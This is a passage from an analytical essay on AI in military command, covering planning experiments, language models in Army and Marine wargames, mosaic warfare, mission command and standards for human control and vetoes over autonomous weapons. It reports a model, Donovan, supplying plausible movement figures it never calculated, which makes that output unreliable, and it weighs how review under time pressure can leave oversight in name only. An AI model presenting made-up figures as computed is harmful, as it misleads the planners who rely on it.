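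This is one team's experience, and a week of practice would have made the team faster anyway. The operators also served as the evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them, which is a sensible way to improve software but a poor way to measure its quality. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the result "validates the potential" of such teams to give commanders more options. In July he still described the data analysis as "ongoing" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Researchers at the latest DASH also collected data on operators' workload (ExecutiveGov, September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment, thinks a well-designed tool can free up some of an operator's attention.

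The Air Force figures are good evidence that software can draft plans very quickly, and fair evidence that the best software can match or beat inexperienced planners on unfamiliar problems. They offer little evidence about tempo, because the people and the programs worked on the same problems separately and nobody measured whether the faster planner would have outpaced an opponent who could react.

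### Army and Marine staffs with language models

The US Army War College tried language models in games with officers who staff theatre armies, the headquarters that run land operations across a region. It used Donovan, a Scale AI product for classified networks. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long game in May 2025. When the staff needed movement times, which planners need to judge whether a fast plan is possible, Donovan supplied plausible figures without calculating them. It also could not reason reliably about geography and lost track of earlier work unless people managed its memory.

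In July 2025 a team of staff officers used Donovan in a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged them from using it at the start, but once they were allowed to, they immediately asked it for a solution. In a few seconds it drafted a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team built on this plan for 30 minutes before noticing the flaw, and even then one member replied that "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay, which was partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

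Another exercise that month exposed a gap in orientation. None of the student strategists responding to a Chinese cyberattack considered Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor the model had mentioned. One missed topic is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such models cannot reason from known facts to an unprecedented possibility. The July team's version of Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current systems can use a calculator for sums and mapping software for routes. People are likely to keep deferring to the machine even after its particular faults are fixed.

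Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report the number of participants, planning times for a team without the software, or blind ratings of the plans. Scale AI, which has an interest in the matter, also says in a paper on wargaming that pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

The Army's Command and General Staff College was more enthusiastic. A January article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI increased the output of a wargame there in November 2025. In a later exercise, which Small Wars Journal (2026) covered in June, one officer was able to write guidance on artillery and intelligence without being an expert in either. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, now averaged 20. A commander who reads a page in two minutes would need 40 minutes for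 such a document instead of six, so the software may add more reading time than it saves in writing.

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, studied its use through surveys and usage records, but did not measure planning times or the quality of plans. Students used the model most at the beginning, when analysing the mission, and less as they moved towards choosing a plan. They also preferred it for subjects they did not know well. In the large final exercise, where more of them worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant and tended to ask one another instead. The pattern is much the same in the captain's table, where software helps most in the first part of the cycle and people make the decision.

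### Objections to speed as an advantage

Critics of faster planning worry first that it produces bad plans. DASH 2 and the July game partly support this worry, while DASH 3 suggests otherwise. A wargame that Small Wars Journal (2026) described in February also suggests that a machine can improve a staff's thinking. The staff reran one turn with different assumptions about artillery and close air support, and friendly combat power fell to between 55% and 70%, depending on which was assumed to be weak. This exposed an assumption the staff hadn't noticed making. The rerun shows only that the model's answers changed sensibly with its inputs, although the article treats it as proof that the model's logic was sound. Still, the staff understood its own plan better afterwards, which Boyd would have counted as progress in orientation.

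A staff can lose something by leaving planning to a machine, even when the machine's plan is good. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and infer that a staff loses some of the benefit of planning if software does it. Officers who have argued over a route for an hour know why the plan avoids a particular bridge. That knowledge helps them improvise when the plan fails, and it is part of the shared understanding that mission command requires. An officer who received the same plan in eight seconds has to learn the reasons some other way, perhaps by using the time saved to question the plan.

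Movement and supply may not keep up with faster planning. Wilcox and Pfaff recall that armies first assigned tanks to the infantry, so the tanks could go only as fast as soldiers walked. Similarly, a battery that receives targets three times as fast will use up its shells in a third of the time, then wait for trucks that drive no faster than before. Uncrewed trucks could help by running all night, but they would still need roads and fuel. The slower the movement, the less a quick decision contributes. Deciding 11 minutes sooner matters a great deal before an eight-minute drive but hardly at all before a two-day voyage.

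Slow movement also makes hasty mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the enemy learns that the captain's software recommends a shift within a minute of any tank movement. He can send three tanks south, wait for her platoon to leave, and drive the rest across the north bridge. She may recognise the trick at once, but her soldiers need eight minutes to get back. Boyd's fighter used the same method when it made a faster pursuer overshoot, and Boyd thought a predictable force had lost much of its security. The captain's best defence is to vary her responses or wait for a second report, though waiting uses up some of the time the software saved.

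Supporters of faster planning can answer much of this by distinguishing the speed of the staff work from the speed of the decision. With the first step down to one minute, the captain could keep her 30-minute cycle and spend 21 minutes deciding instead of ten, using the extra time to check the drones' reports and ask her lieutenants. Ohlund makes a related case for having many plans. A bomber may be able to approach its target from several directions, each with different risks, and a commander who has worked them all out can wait to choose until the situation is clearer.

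This is the most attractive use of the technology, but whether the captain can choose it also depends on the enemy. If he uses the time he saves to move sooner, her 21 minutes may be too long. The pressure to act quickly would be worst where weapons also arrive quickly, as with missiles, and there it raises the danger that two fast systems will escalate before anyone has time to restrain them.

### Lacey's argument about intent

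James Lacey takes this competition to its limit. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, an essay for Small Wars Journal in August, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. Any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He then argues that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, which he admits is counterintuitive. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

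1. AI companies will build artificial general intelligence, which can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, by 2035 at the latest.
2. Such systems will observe, orient and decide faster than people can follow.
3. A force that stops for human approval will therefore always be acting on an out-of-date picture.
4. People can still influence the battle through what they tell the machines before it starts.
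5. So the quality of the commander's intent, and of the education behind it, will decide who wins.

Lacey reaches his date by doubling the most pessimistic forecast he cites from leaders of AI companies. He classes the systems of August 2026 as narrow AI but notes that Anthropic's models write as much as 80% of their own code, so the first premise may be less of a leap than he suggests.

The third premise depends heavily on the kind of fight. In the captain's table, a machine that decided instantly would cut the total to the eight-minute drive, making her company 3.75 times as fast as at the start. With a human who decided in two minutes, the total would be ten. A fully automated enemy would therefore have an edge of two minutes in ten, which would matter in only some battles. When the action takes a second or less, as in jamming, cyberattacks or missile defence, those two minutes are nearly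 the whole cycle. Lacey's prediction that humans on the loop mean defeat is plausible for these fights but much too sweeping for an armoured advance or a blockade.

He could make a better argument that does not rely on speed. If machines decide *better* than people, requiring human approval would harm a force even when it had plenty of time. Chess went through a similar change. CNAS cited Garry Kasparov's observation that people working with computers could beat either alone, and used it as a model for future headquarters, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. War is less orderly than chess, and nobody has shown that machines have reached that point in command. DASH 3 found that they had for one step of planning, on problems that most of the people had never trained for.

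If Lacey is right about the machines, intent would matter far more than it does now. The colonel's two sentences about tanks and the hospital left the captain to fill in most of the robots' order herself. Lacey's machines could presumably fill those gaps as a good lieutenant would. But a lieutenant can ask questions, and a colonel who sees that his intent was badly worded can change it the same afternoon. In a battle that moves faster than people can think, an error in the intent might do all its damage before anyone noticed it. Lacey also assumes that such systems would remain aligned, meaning they would keep pursuing the aims people gave them.

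His third proposition is hard to reconcile with the first two. Officers have mostly learned to judge war by planning and fighting, and Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routinely handing this work to machines could weaken the judgement it builds. The generals whose intent is supposed to decide Lacey's wars would never have run a battle themselves. Military schools would have to give them that experience in wargames, run at human speed and without the software for at least part of the time.

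## Whether machines widen or narrow junior commanders' freedom

The captain at the river has so far had sole use of her machines because jamming kept her superiors from seeing what she saw. When the links work, her colonel, his brigade commander and a general on another continent can also watch the south bridge through her camera. A general who uses the video to direct a platoon gains freedom to decide, while the platoon's lieutenant loses some. Machines could therefore increase commanders' total autonomy while reducing that of junior commanders, whom mission command was supposed to free.

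### What a junior leader gains

Much of a junior officer's dependence on headquarters used to be practical. A company commander had to ask for an aircraft to see what was behind a hill, and usually had to ask for artillery to hit it. With small drones she can do both herself. In Ukraine, companies and battlegroups on both sides can strike 15 kilometres away, brigades 40 and divisions 90 to 120, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships Modern Combined Arms Operations*.

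Giving junior commanders the ability to plan is harder than giving them firepower. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) argue that under mission command as the US military practises it, a junior leader who loses contact with her superiors has no planning staff. She may then decide badly or fall back on textbook tactics that the enemy can predict.

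The study's remedy is mosaic warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that also paid for the study. It would replace some large, expensive ships, aircraft and units with many smaller, cheaper ones that commanders could combine and recombine quickly. People could not keep track of so many pieces, so the study pairs "human command" with "machine control". The commander works out an approach, enters the tasks she wants done and estimates the enemy's strength. The software lists the units she can currently reach, and she chooses which to make available. The software then matches units to tasks much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers. Each unit bids for tasks according to its position, condition and abilities, the software assembles the bids into complete plans, and the commander picks one.

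The scheme also changes who commands whom. Network-centric warfare tried to build a communications network to suit the chain of command. Clark and colleagues would instead assign units to commanders who can still communicate with them. At the river, the software might have detected that the captain was the only officer who could still reach an engineer platoon and a mortar section from another company, and put both under her command. She would then have had more troops after the jamming than before it.

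### The mosaic wargames

CSBA tried the idea in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, it confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third, the hardest, it had to break up a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. One team used conventional forces and planning methods. The other had mosaic forces of roughly equal strength, a command cell that set the strategy, and three planning cells that each worked with a mock-up of the control software.

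The mosaic cells planned faster, varied less in how long they took to plan, and ran more operations at once. In the third game, only the mosaic cells achieved the objective, and they needed just two of the three phases. They lost more units than the conventional team, but most of these were small or uncrewed, and the total cost of their losses was less than a third of the conventional team's.

This is weak evidence about how such a force would fight. The designers assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. The enemy followed a script, so nobody could tell whether the mosaic force's complexity would have confused a real opponent. The mosaic cells also had more people in total than the conventional team, which may explain part of their higher output. Clark and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

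The games offer less encouraging evidence about freedom, because players commanded a large force but had rather little say in how it fought. A commander who disliked all three proposed plans could not write her own. She had to change her task orders and run the software again, because the designers wanted to stop players from returning to familiar tactics. Players could still adjust priorities, the estimate of the enemy and the balance of crewed and uncrewed units, which gave them real influence. But they tended to accept the proposed plans without much analysis, and they paid considerable attention to a single score for each plan's merit.

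The players also did a senior officer's job, since each planning cell ran a third of a task force's mosaic units. The conventional team's experience bears most directly on junior leaders. In the third game, its returning players assumed that the crewed units below them would act independently under mission command. This freed the team from planning tactics in detail, and the gap between the two teams in the number of operations narrowed. Trusting subordinates therefore provided some of the benefit that the software did. This was no longer enough when losses mounted and the team went back to working out tactics itself. Its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

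The software does not reserve this freedom for junior commanders. DARPA's *Mosaic Warfare* compares a combatant commander, one of the most senior officers in the American forces, to a football coach who chooses players and positions them for each play, which makes a lieutenant one of the players.

### Tactical generals

Senior officers have used new communications to intervene in distant battles since at least the Crimean War of 1853–56, when generals in England found they could telegraph daily plans to the front. In 1975 American forces tried to rescue the Mayaguez, a cargo ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he "just turned the radios off". *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) recounts both episodes and argues that drones and live data links had made this habit much worse.

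A "tactical general" is a senior officer who makes decisions that belong several ranks below. One four-star general proudly described watching drone video of a compound for two hours, ordering the strike himself and choosing the size of the bomb. During a manhunt, a brigadier general in Baghdad radioed a special forces captain four levels below him to say where to put individual soldiers. A battalion commander in Iraq took instructions on positioning his units from four generals who had 12 stars between them.

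Singer concedes that a commander knows his own intent best, and that the four-star general would have had to answer for any civilian deaths. The general's two hours of watching may well have made the strike safer. But nobody was doing the general's own job during that time, and most targets do not stay in one place for two hours.

Generals also tend to overestimate how much they can learn from a screen. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. A year later in Iraq, General Tommy Franks saw several American units on his digital map with no Iraqi units near them. He concluded that they were idle and berated his land commander. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against bands of irregulars too small to appear on the map.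 In Boyd's terms, both headquarters could observe the battle but had oriented themselves wrongly.

Singer's evidence is mostly interviews, often with officers who resented the interference. Generals' helpful phone calls are probably retold less often, so it is hard to know how common the harmful ones were. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also suited tactical generals unusually well, because communication links were reliable and there were few large battles at any one time. In a bigger war, a division might have more than a hundred platoons in action, and its general could watch only a handful. Interference by officers nearer the front may be a greater concern. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* says that a brigade commander can now see live events that once only battalion, company or platoon commanders saw, and warns of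 "technologically enabled micromanagement".

### Whether automation ends mission command

Software might remove the limit on how many platoons one general can direct. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that it could end mission command. They argue that automation speeds up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding still needs human judgement. Senior leaders who have a fast, detailed picture and machines that carry out orders at once have less need of the officers in between. Decisions therefore move upward, and commanders who used to guide a team now direct its every move. Leaders may even bypass their own staffs if they come to see the software as an oracle.

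Two advances show how much easier it has already become for superiors to control commanders in the field. Germany's 7th Panzer Division had great freedom in France in 1940, when no headquarters had the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the whole chain of command could track the US 1st Marine Division's advance into Iraq, so its commander was free only because his superiors chose not to intervene. In Afghanistan superiors often did intervene, and the theatre commander had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

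This comparison is the pessimists' best argument. A junior commander used to have some of her freedom because she was far from her superiors, and they could not take it back. Now they can, so her freedom depends on their restraint. But Simonetti and Tripodi do not show that superiors will fail to restrain themselves. The rules in Afghanistan probably came more from worry about civilian deaths than from the quality of the video, though good links made such rules workable.

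Cheap machines may also give superiors less reason to interfere. McClure (2000), in *Technology and Command*, forecast "a return to command-by-direction", in which one commander gives orders to everybody. He thought delegation had worked when resources were plentiful, speed mattered and one unit's failure did not endanger the whole plan, and he expected a shrinking American military to lose those conditions. Small drones restore some of them. A brigade that can replace a lost drone by the evening loses less from a lieutenant's mistake than an air force that has risked a bomber. This applies only to the loss of the machine, since a misdirected cheap drone can still hit a school.

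### Moving control up and down

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, reject the assumption behind the dispute so far that control belongs at one level. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why and what to do about it. Sensors have made awareness plentiful without making understanding any less rare. The person who understands the situation may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Under what they call flexive command, the decision should go to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time.

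They list the conditions that should move control in each direction:

| Reasons to hold control higher up | Reasons to push it down |
|---|---|
| Failure would have grave strategic or political effects | Units must keep adapting |
| The problem is complex | Decisions must be quick |
| Learning from mistakes is expensive | Important details do not come across on a screen or radio |
| Few operations are under way | Many operations are under way |
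| | Communications are poor |

Under this scheme, if the crossing was the colonel's only fight that day, he could reasonably have directed the captain closely while the radio worked. Control should have passed to her once the radio was jammed. Hill and Niemi have little sympathy for officers who would have resented the close direction, writing that defeat and death "are even worse for morale" than micromanagement.

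They also argue that fully automated units could narrow junior commanders' freedom. Fast fighting usually favours the officer on the spot, but a group of robots that coordinates at machine speed would leave a nearby lieutenant little to do, because she would be too slow to help and might disrupt the coordination. People would then make the decisions that matter earlier and higher up the chain of command. This is plausible for a swarm attacking a ship. It fits the river example less well, because there the robots needed somebody nearby to realise what the trucks with the floating bridge were for.

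Flexive command is difficult because somebody has to judge who understands the situation best, and the senior officer will normally make that judgement. Franks, looking at his map in 2003, would have judged that he understood it best. Control is also easier to centralise than to delegate. A captain who has taken detailed instructions for six months is unlikely to show good judgement in the first hour after the radio fails. Hill and Niemi accept that armies must train subordinates to operate in isolation, but a few exercises a year may not be enough. An army that wants to delegate in emergencies probably has to delegate on ordinary days too, even on some when headquarters would have decided better.

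### Command culture

In a 2025 War on the Rocks article on the Army, AI and mission command, Benjamin Jensen and Major General Jake Kwon take the optimistic side. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose platoons have robot vehicles with sensors, mortars and attack drones. The captain studies live data from drones and satellites, sees which ground will protect the flank and sends a platoon there. Algorithms suggest where to set ambushes, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give their own orders. Jensen and Kwon conclude that AI adds to mission command instead of replacing it. They think a soldier could eventually tell a swarm the intent and get back an estimate of the chance of success.

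The satellites in this story presumably send the same pictures to higher headquarters, yet nobody there calls the captain, and Jensen and Kwon do not explain why. They mainly recommend education, with every soldier learning how AI uses data and how an enemy can manipulate it, and officers practising tactical decisions with AI tools. This would help junior commanders use freedom but would do less to make their seniors grant it.

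Hofstetter, Geller and Gerster (2025), in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* (The Defence Horizon Journal), argue that AI can either narrow or widen junior commanders' freedom. It can narrow it by giving a headquarters a nearly complete view of the battle, or widen it by running on a small unit's own equipment and helping that unit make decisions when it is cut off. They want commanders to move along a continuum between central and delegated control, for example by taking control briefly to coordinate a large operation and then handing it back. They also insist that only the intent should be set centrally, since even Russian commanders leave execution to subordinates.

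Hofstetter and colleagues think command culture decides whether AI widens or narrows junior commanders' freedom, and that Western armies may be especially well placed to use it to empower juniors because they have a tradition of delegation. Singer's stories fit this view poorly, because his tactical generals served in forces that already preached decentralised command. Hofstetter and colleagues also cite a French Army warning that "centralising digital tools" can paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative. Culture surely matters, but it is hard to observe beforehand, so a lieutenant who wants to know how free she is would learn more from four practical arrangements.

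### Four arrangements that settle it

A captain who can see and plan but must ask permission before firing has gained knowledge but not much freedom. Live video makes it easier for senior commanders to keep the authority to release weapons, because they can now look at a distant target before approving the strike.

*Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) suggests how a superior could still influence subordinates' decisions after losing radio contact. Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wants commanders to train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and load them into subordinate headquarters when a war starts. The software would pick targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto, and would share the choice of tactics with humans. It would express the commander's intent in far more detail than a written order. That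 would save an isolated captain a lot of work, but it would also settle questions that a two-sentence order from her colonel would have left to her. Hinote wants subordinates to have tools for correcting the software while it runs, and how much freedom they keep would depend on which settings those tools let them change.

Designers can also set what senior officers see by default. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes that AI condense field data on its way up and distil guidance on its way down, and it treats unequal information as a pillar of mission command. A general who receives a summary of a firefight can interfere in far fewer details than one who receives the video.

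Jamming frees a junior commander from supervision, but it may also cut her off from her drones. Machine autonomy helps her most in this situation, because robots that can work without a link remain useful.

A general who could have watched a strike can less easily excuse himself by saying he wasn't there, so the risk of punishment gives him a reason to watch. That risk also affects junior officers. A Marine officer in Afghanistan told Singer that three senior commanders had given him conflicting orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base. He took the town. As a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, he felt secure enough to risk his career, but a newer officer might not have.

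### One drone unit, two sets of rules

Suppose a battalion owns a drone platoon under a lieutenant, with surveillance drones and attack drones that fly at 90 kilometres an hour. The brigade above it could run the platoon in either of these ways without changing any equipment:

| | Delegated rules | Retained rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may release an attack drone | The lieutenant, away from protected buildings | The brigade commander |
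| Who ranks the targets in the software | The lieutenant can reorder the list | Only brigade staff can; mortars rank low |
| Who sees the live video | The platoon and the battalion | The brigade as well |
| If the link to brigade fails | Carry on within the battalion's intent | Attack drones stay on the ground |
| After a mistake | A review asks whether the decision was reasonable at the time | The miss goes on the lieutenant's record |

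The retained rules somewhat resemble Russian practice. Most small Russian surveillance drones come under a battalion or brigade, whose headquarters receives the video first, according to Trench Art's *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in 2025 Russia also began collecting drone video, strike results and each pilot's performance under a personal identifier. Russia is collecting these records to develop AI software, but they could also be used for discipline.

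In the morning an enemy mortar six kilometres away starts shelling one of the battalion's companies. The mortar crew will move after ten minutes. A surveillance drone finds the mortar in two minutes, and an attack drone needs four minutes to reach it once a strike is approved. Under the delegated rules the lieutenant decides in one minute, and the drone hits the mortar seven minutes after the shelling began. Under the retained rules her request to the brigade waits six minutes behind higher-ranked targets, and the drone arrives two minutes after the crew has left. The brigade would have had to answer within four minutes for the drone to arrive in time.

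At midday the drones spot three men unloading a pickup truck behind enemy lines. They are a friendly reconnaissance team, and only the brigade knows they are there. If the lieutenant has been delegated the authority to fire, she attacks and kills two of them, whereas if the brigade has retained it, the brigade refuses the attack at once. Here the higher headquarters does understand the situation better. However, it could also have prevented the deaths while leaving the authority with the lieutenant, by marking a zone on her map where she must hold fire. More people would then know roughly where a secret team is.

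In the afternoon, jamming cuts the link to the brigade just as the enemy attacks. The lieutenant can still fly the drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Under the delegated rules she uses them against the attack, although the reconnaissance team may have moved since her map was last updated. She has to keep them on the ground if the retained rules apply.

The delegated rules give the battalion's drone platoon lieutenant more freedom, but they change little for the company commander under mortar fire, who still has to ask the platoon for help. The battalion would have to give her some of the drones to widen her choices, and it would then have fewer to concentrate where the enemy attacked.

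The rule on mistakes could undo the others. Suppose the brigade keeps the other delegated rules but has dismissed the last lieutenant for hitting the wrong truck. The new lieutenant is allowed to fire without asking, but she will probably call the brigade first whenever the link works, and if the call takes six minutes, the mortar will get away again.

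## Whether faster decisions weaken or strengthen human control

A brigade that keeps the authority to release its drones has firm control over them, but if it takes six minutes to answer a request to strike an enemy mortar, the mortar may be gone. The brigade could strike faster by letting software choose the targets while an officer watches and steps in when necessary. Supporters of autonomous warfare say the officer would still be in control, but critics expect that she would end up only watching. Who is right depends partly on how fast the software works and partly on what control requires, which governments have argued about for more than a decade.

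### Three standards for control

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon can be enough, without steering it by hand. The captain at the river exercised this judgment when she wrote the order for her robots. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to think about what the robots do afterwards.

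Campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control". Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN delegates, gave it four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention
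- accountability to a certain standard

This standard is the strictest of the three on speed. A weapon fails it if nobody can act in time, no matter how accurate the weapon is.

The UN's wording comes from a group of governmental experts (GGE) that met from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE, 2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether this phrase would let people exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target. If it does, a weapon's speed after launch hardly matters, because the person's control ends before the weapon starts to act.

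The group has not really settled this. According to one UN transcript, Greece accepted the new phrase "control and human judgment" in one paragraph, although it preferred the earlier wording. According to another, Turkey said the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, their chair told a later UN meeting. But states read the new phrase so differently that they have not agreed on much.

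The treaty talks that followed also ended in compromise. At a review conference in Geneva that closed on November 21, countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure.

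The American standard may change soon too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and requires the Pentagon to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft is much more specific than the directive, but a designer could perhaps meet its requirements with a stop button that operators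 don't have time to use.

### When a veto is real

Whether anyone has time to press the button is something an army can work out for each weapon. A veto is real only if a person can notice what the machine is about to do, judge it and send the order to stop before the machine's action takes effect:

*time to notice* + *time to judge* + *time to transmit* < *time until the effect*

Suppose an officer supervises a small attack drone that shows her its chosen target before it dives. The figures here are invented.

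| Situation | Notice | Judge | Transmit | Total | Time until impact | Real veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone circles before diving | 5 s | 20 s | 2 s | 27 s | 60 s | Yes |
| The drone dives at once | 5 s | 20 s | 2 s | 27 s | 15 s | No |
| It circles, but jamming delays her signal | 5 s | 20 s | 40 s | 65 s | 60 s | No |
| It circles, but she is watching six drones | 45 s | 20 s | 2 s | 67 s | 60 s | No |

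The drone is no faster in the last two rows than in the first. A poor link or a heavy workload can leave the supervisor with a veto in name only, even if the weapon is unchanged, so testing the drone alone would not show whether she has control.

ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. The rule would prevent designs that give people no chance to decide. In the table, though, the officer has only just noticed the target after five seconds and still needs 20 seconds to judge it. The legal minimum might also become the usual time allowed, since a designer who wants speed has little reason to offer more.

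The timing test applies to a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for her approval, but she can still approve too quickly. How quickly she approves depends largely on how many proposals she receives.

Suppose software sends a targeting cell 60 proposals an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes. That is 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy three reviewers working without breaks. In practice three would be too few, because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the backlog for three reviewers tends to keep growing. With four, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about a minute and a half before a review starts. A single reviewer would have one minute per proposal, or 15 seconds if better software raised the flow to 240 an hour.

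### The case that speed weakens control

Critics of faster decisions can put their argument like this:

1. A person controls a use of force only if she can understand what the machine proposes and refuse it.
2. Understanding and refusing take time.
3. Faster machines leave less time for each decision, because attacks happen sooner or because there are more of them.
4. Nobody gives the time back by slowing the machines or adding reviewers.
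5. So people go on approving strikes without really deciding on them.

ARI accepts that autonomy has real military value but thinks it helps most when there is more data than people can read, very little time, or no radio link, which is also when people are least able to catch the software's mistakes. ARI adds that machine-learning software can fail without warning in unfamiliar places. A model trained on aerial images of Houston, for example, may do badly on images of Russia, and its output would still look confident, so the reviewer would see no sign in it that more time was needed.

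A human reviewer can be useful without repeating all the machine's work, because checking an answer can take far less time than producing it. An officer can see that a target is next to a school without searching through 200 drone images again. She may also have information that the software lacks, like the brigade staff who knew that the three men unloading a truck were a friendly team. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 was therefore too strict in arguing that review adds little unless the reviewer repeats all the work, which would remove much of the reason for using the machine. The article does accept that reviewers catch real errors in some settings, and it mainly argues that armies should be honest about where they do.

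Giving a commander more time for the final approval may restore only part of her control if the important choices came earlier. Military decisions are processes rather than single events, according to a 2022 article in E-International Relations. American staffs, for example, plan "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to make a key choice, and list her options beforehand. If events meet certain criteria, she picks from the list. Software that judged whether events met the criteria would strongly influence her choice even if she took ten minutes over it. This is close to Bode's point about software that discards plans before anyone sees them.

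The argument's weakest premise is that an army would not restore the review time lost to faster decisions. An army could avoid leaving one reviewer with 240 proposals an hour by adding staff, limiting the number of proposals or making the drone circle for longer. Recent American practice gives some reason to doubt that it would. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in an October audit of ten military AI projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. Its staff do not review strikes, but the vacancies suggest that the military may also be unwilling to pay for many more reviewers.

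### How people treat a machine's advice

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a bad strike because she trusts the software too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had help from a very reliable but imperfect computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. These volunteers missed events the computer failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring.

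In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and tested how they responded to advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent. If training has the same effect, a short course on AI could make officers worse at reviewing its advice, while a longer course could make them better.

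The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The evidence from officers is more recent but more limited. The Army War College's game of July 2025 showed that trained staff officers can defer to a machine when they shouldn't, but a single game can't show how often they do. Neither the game nor the two experiments mainly tested time pressure, so they support the claim about speed only indirectly. Hurried people probably check less, but how much less would matter a good deal to anyone choosing between 15 seconds and three minutes.

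Deferring to software is often reasonable, since in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment the best tool produced viable plans far more often than people did. But people who review a very reliable machine's proposals get little practice at finding errors. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who sees 20 an hour will meet a wrong one about once every five hours. Most people would find it hard to check the hundredth proposal as carefully as the first. Better software could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while making human review less effective at catching those that remain. An army could test its reviewers by inserting proposals it knows are wrong, provided nobody could act on them.

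### The authority vacuum

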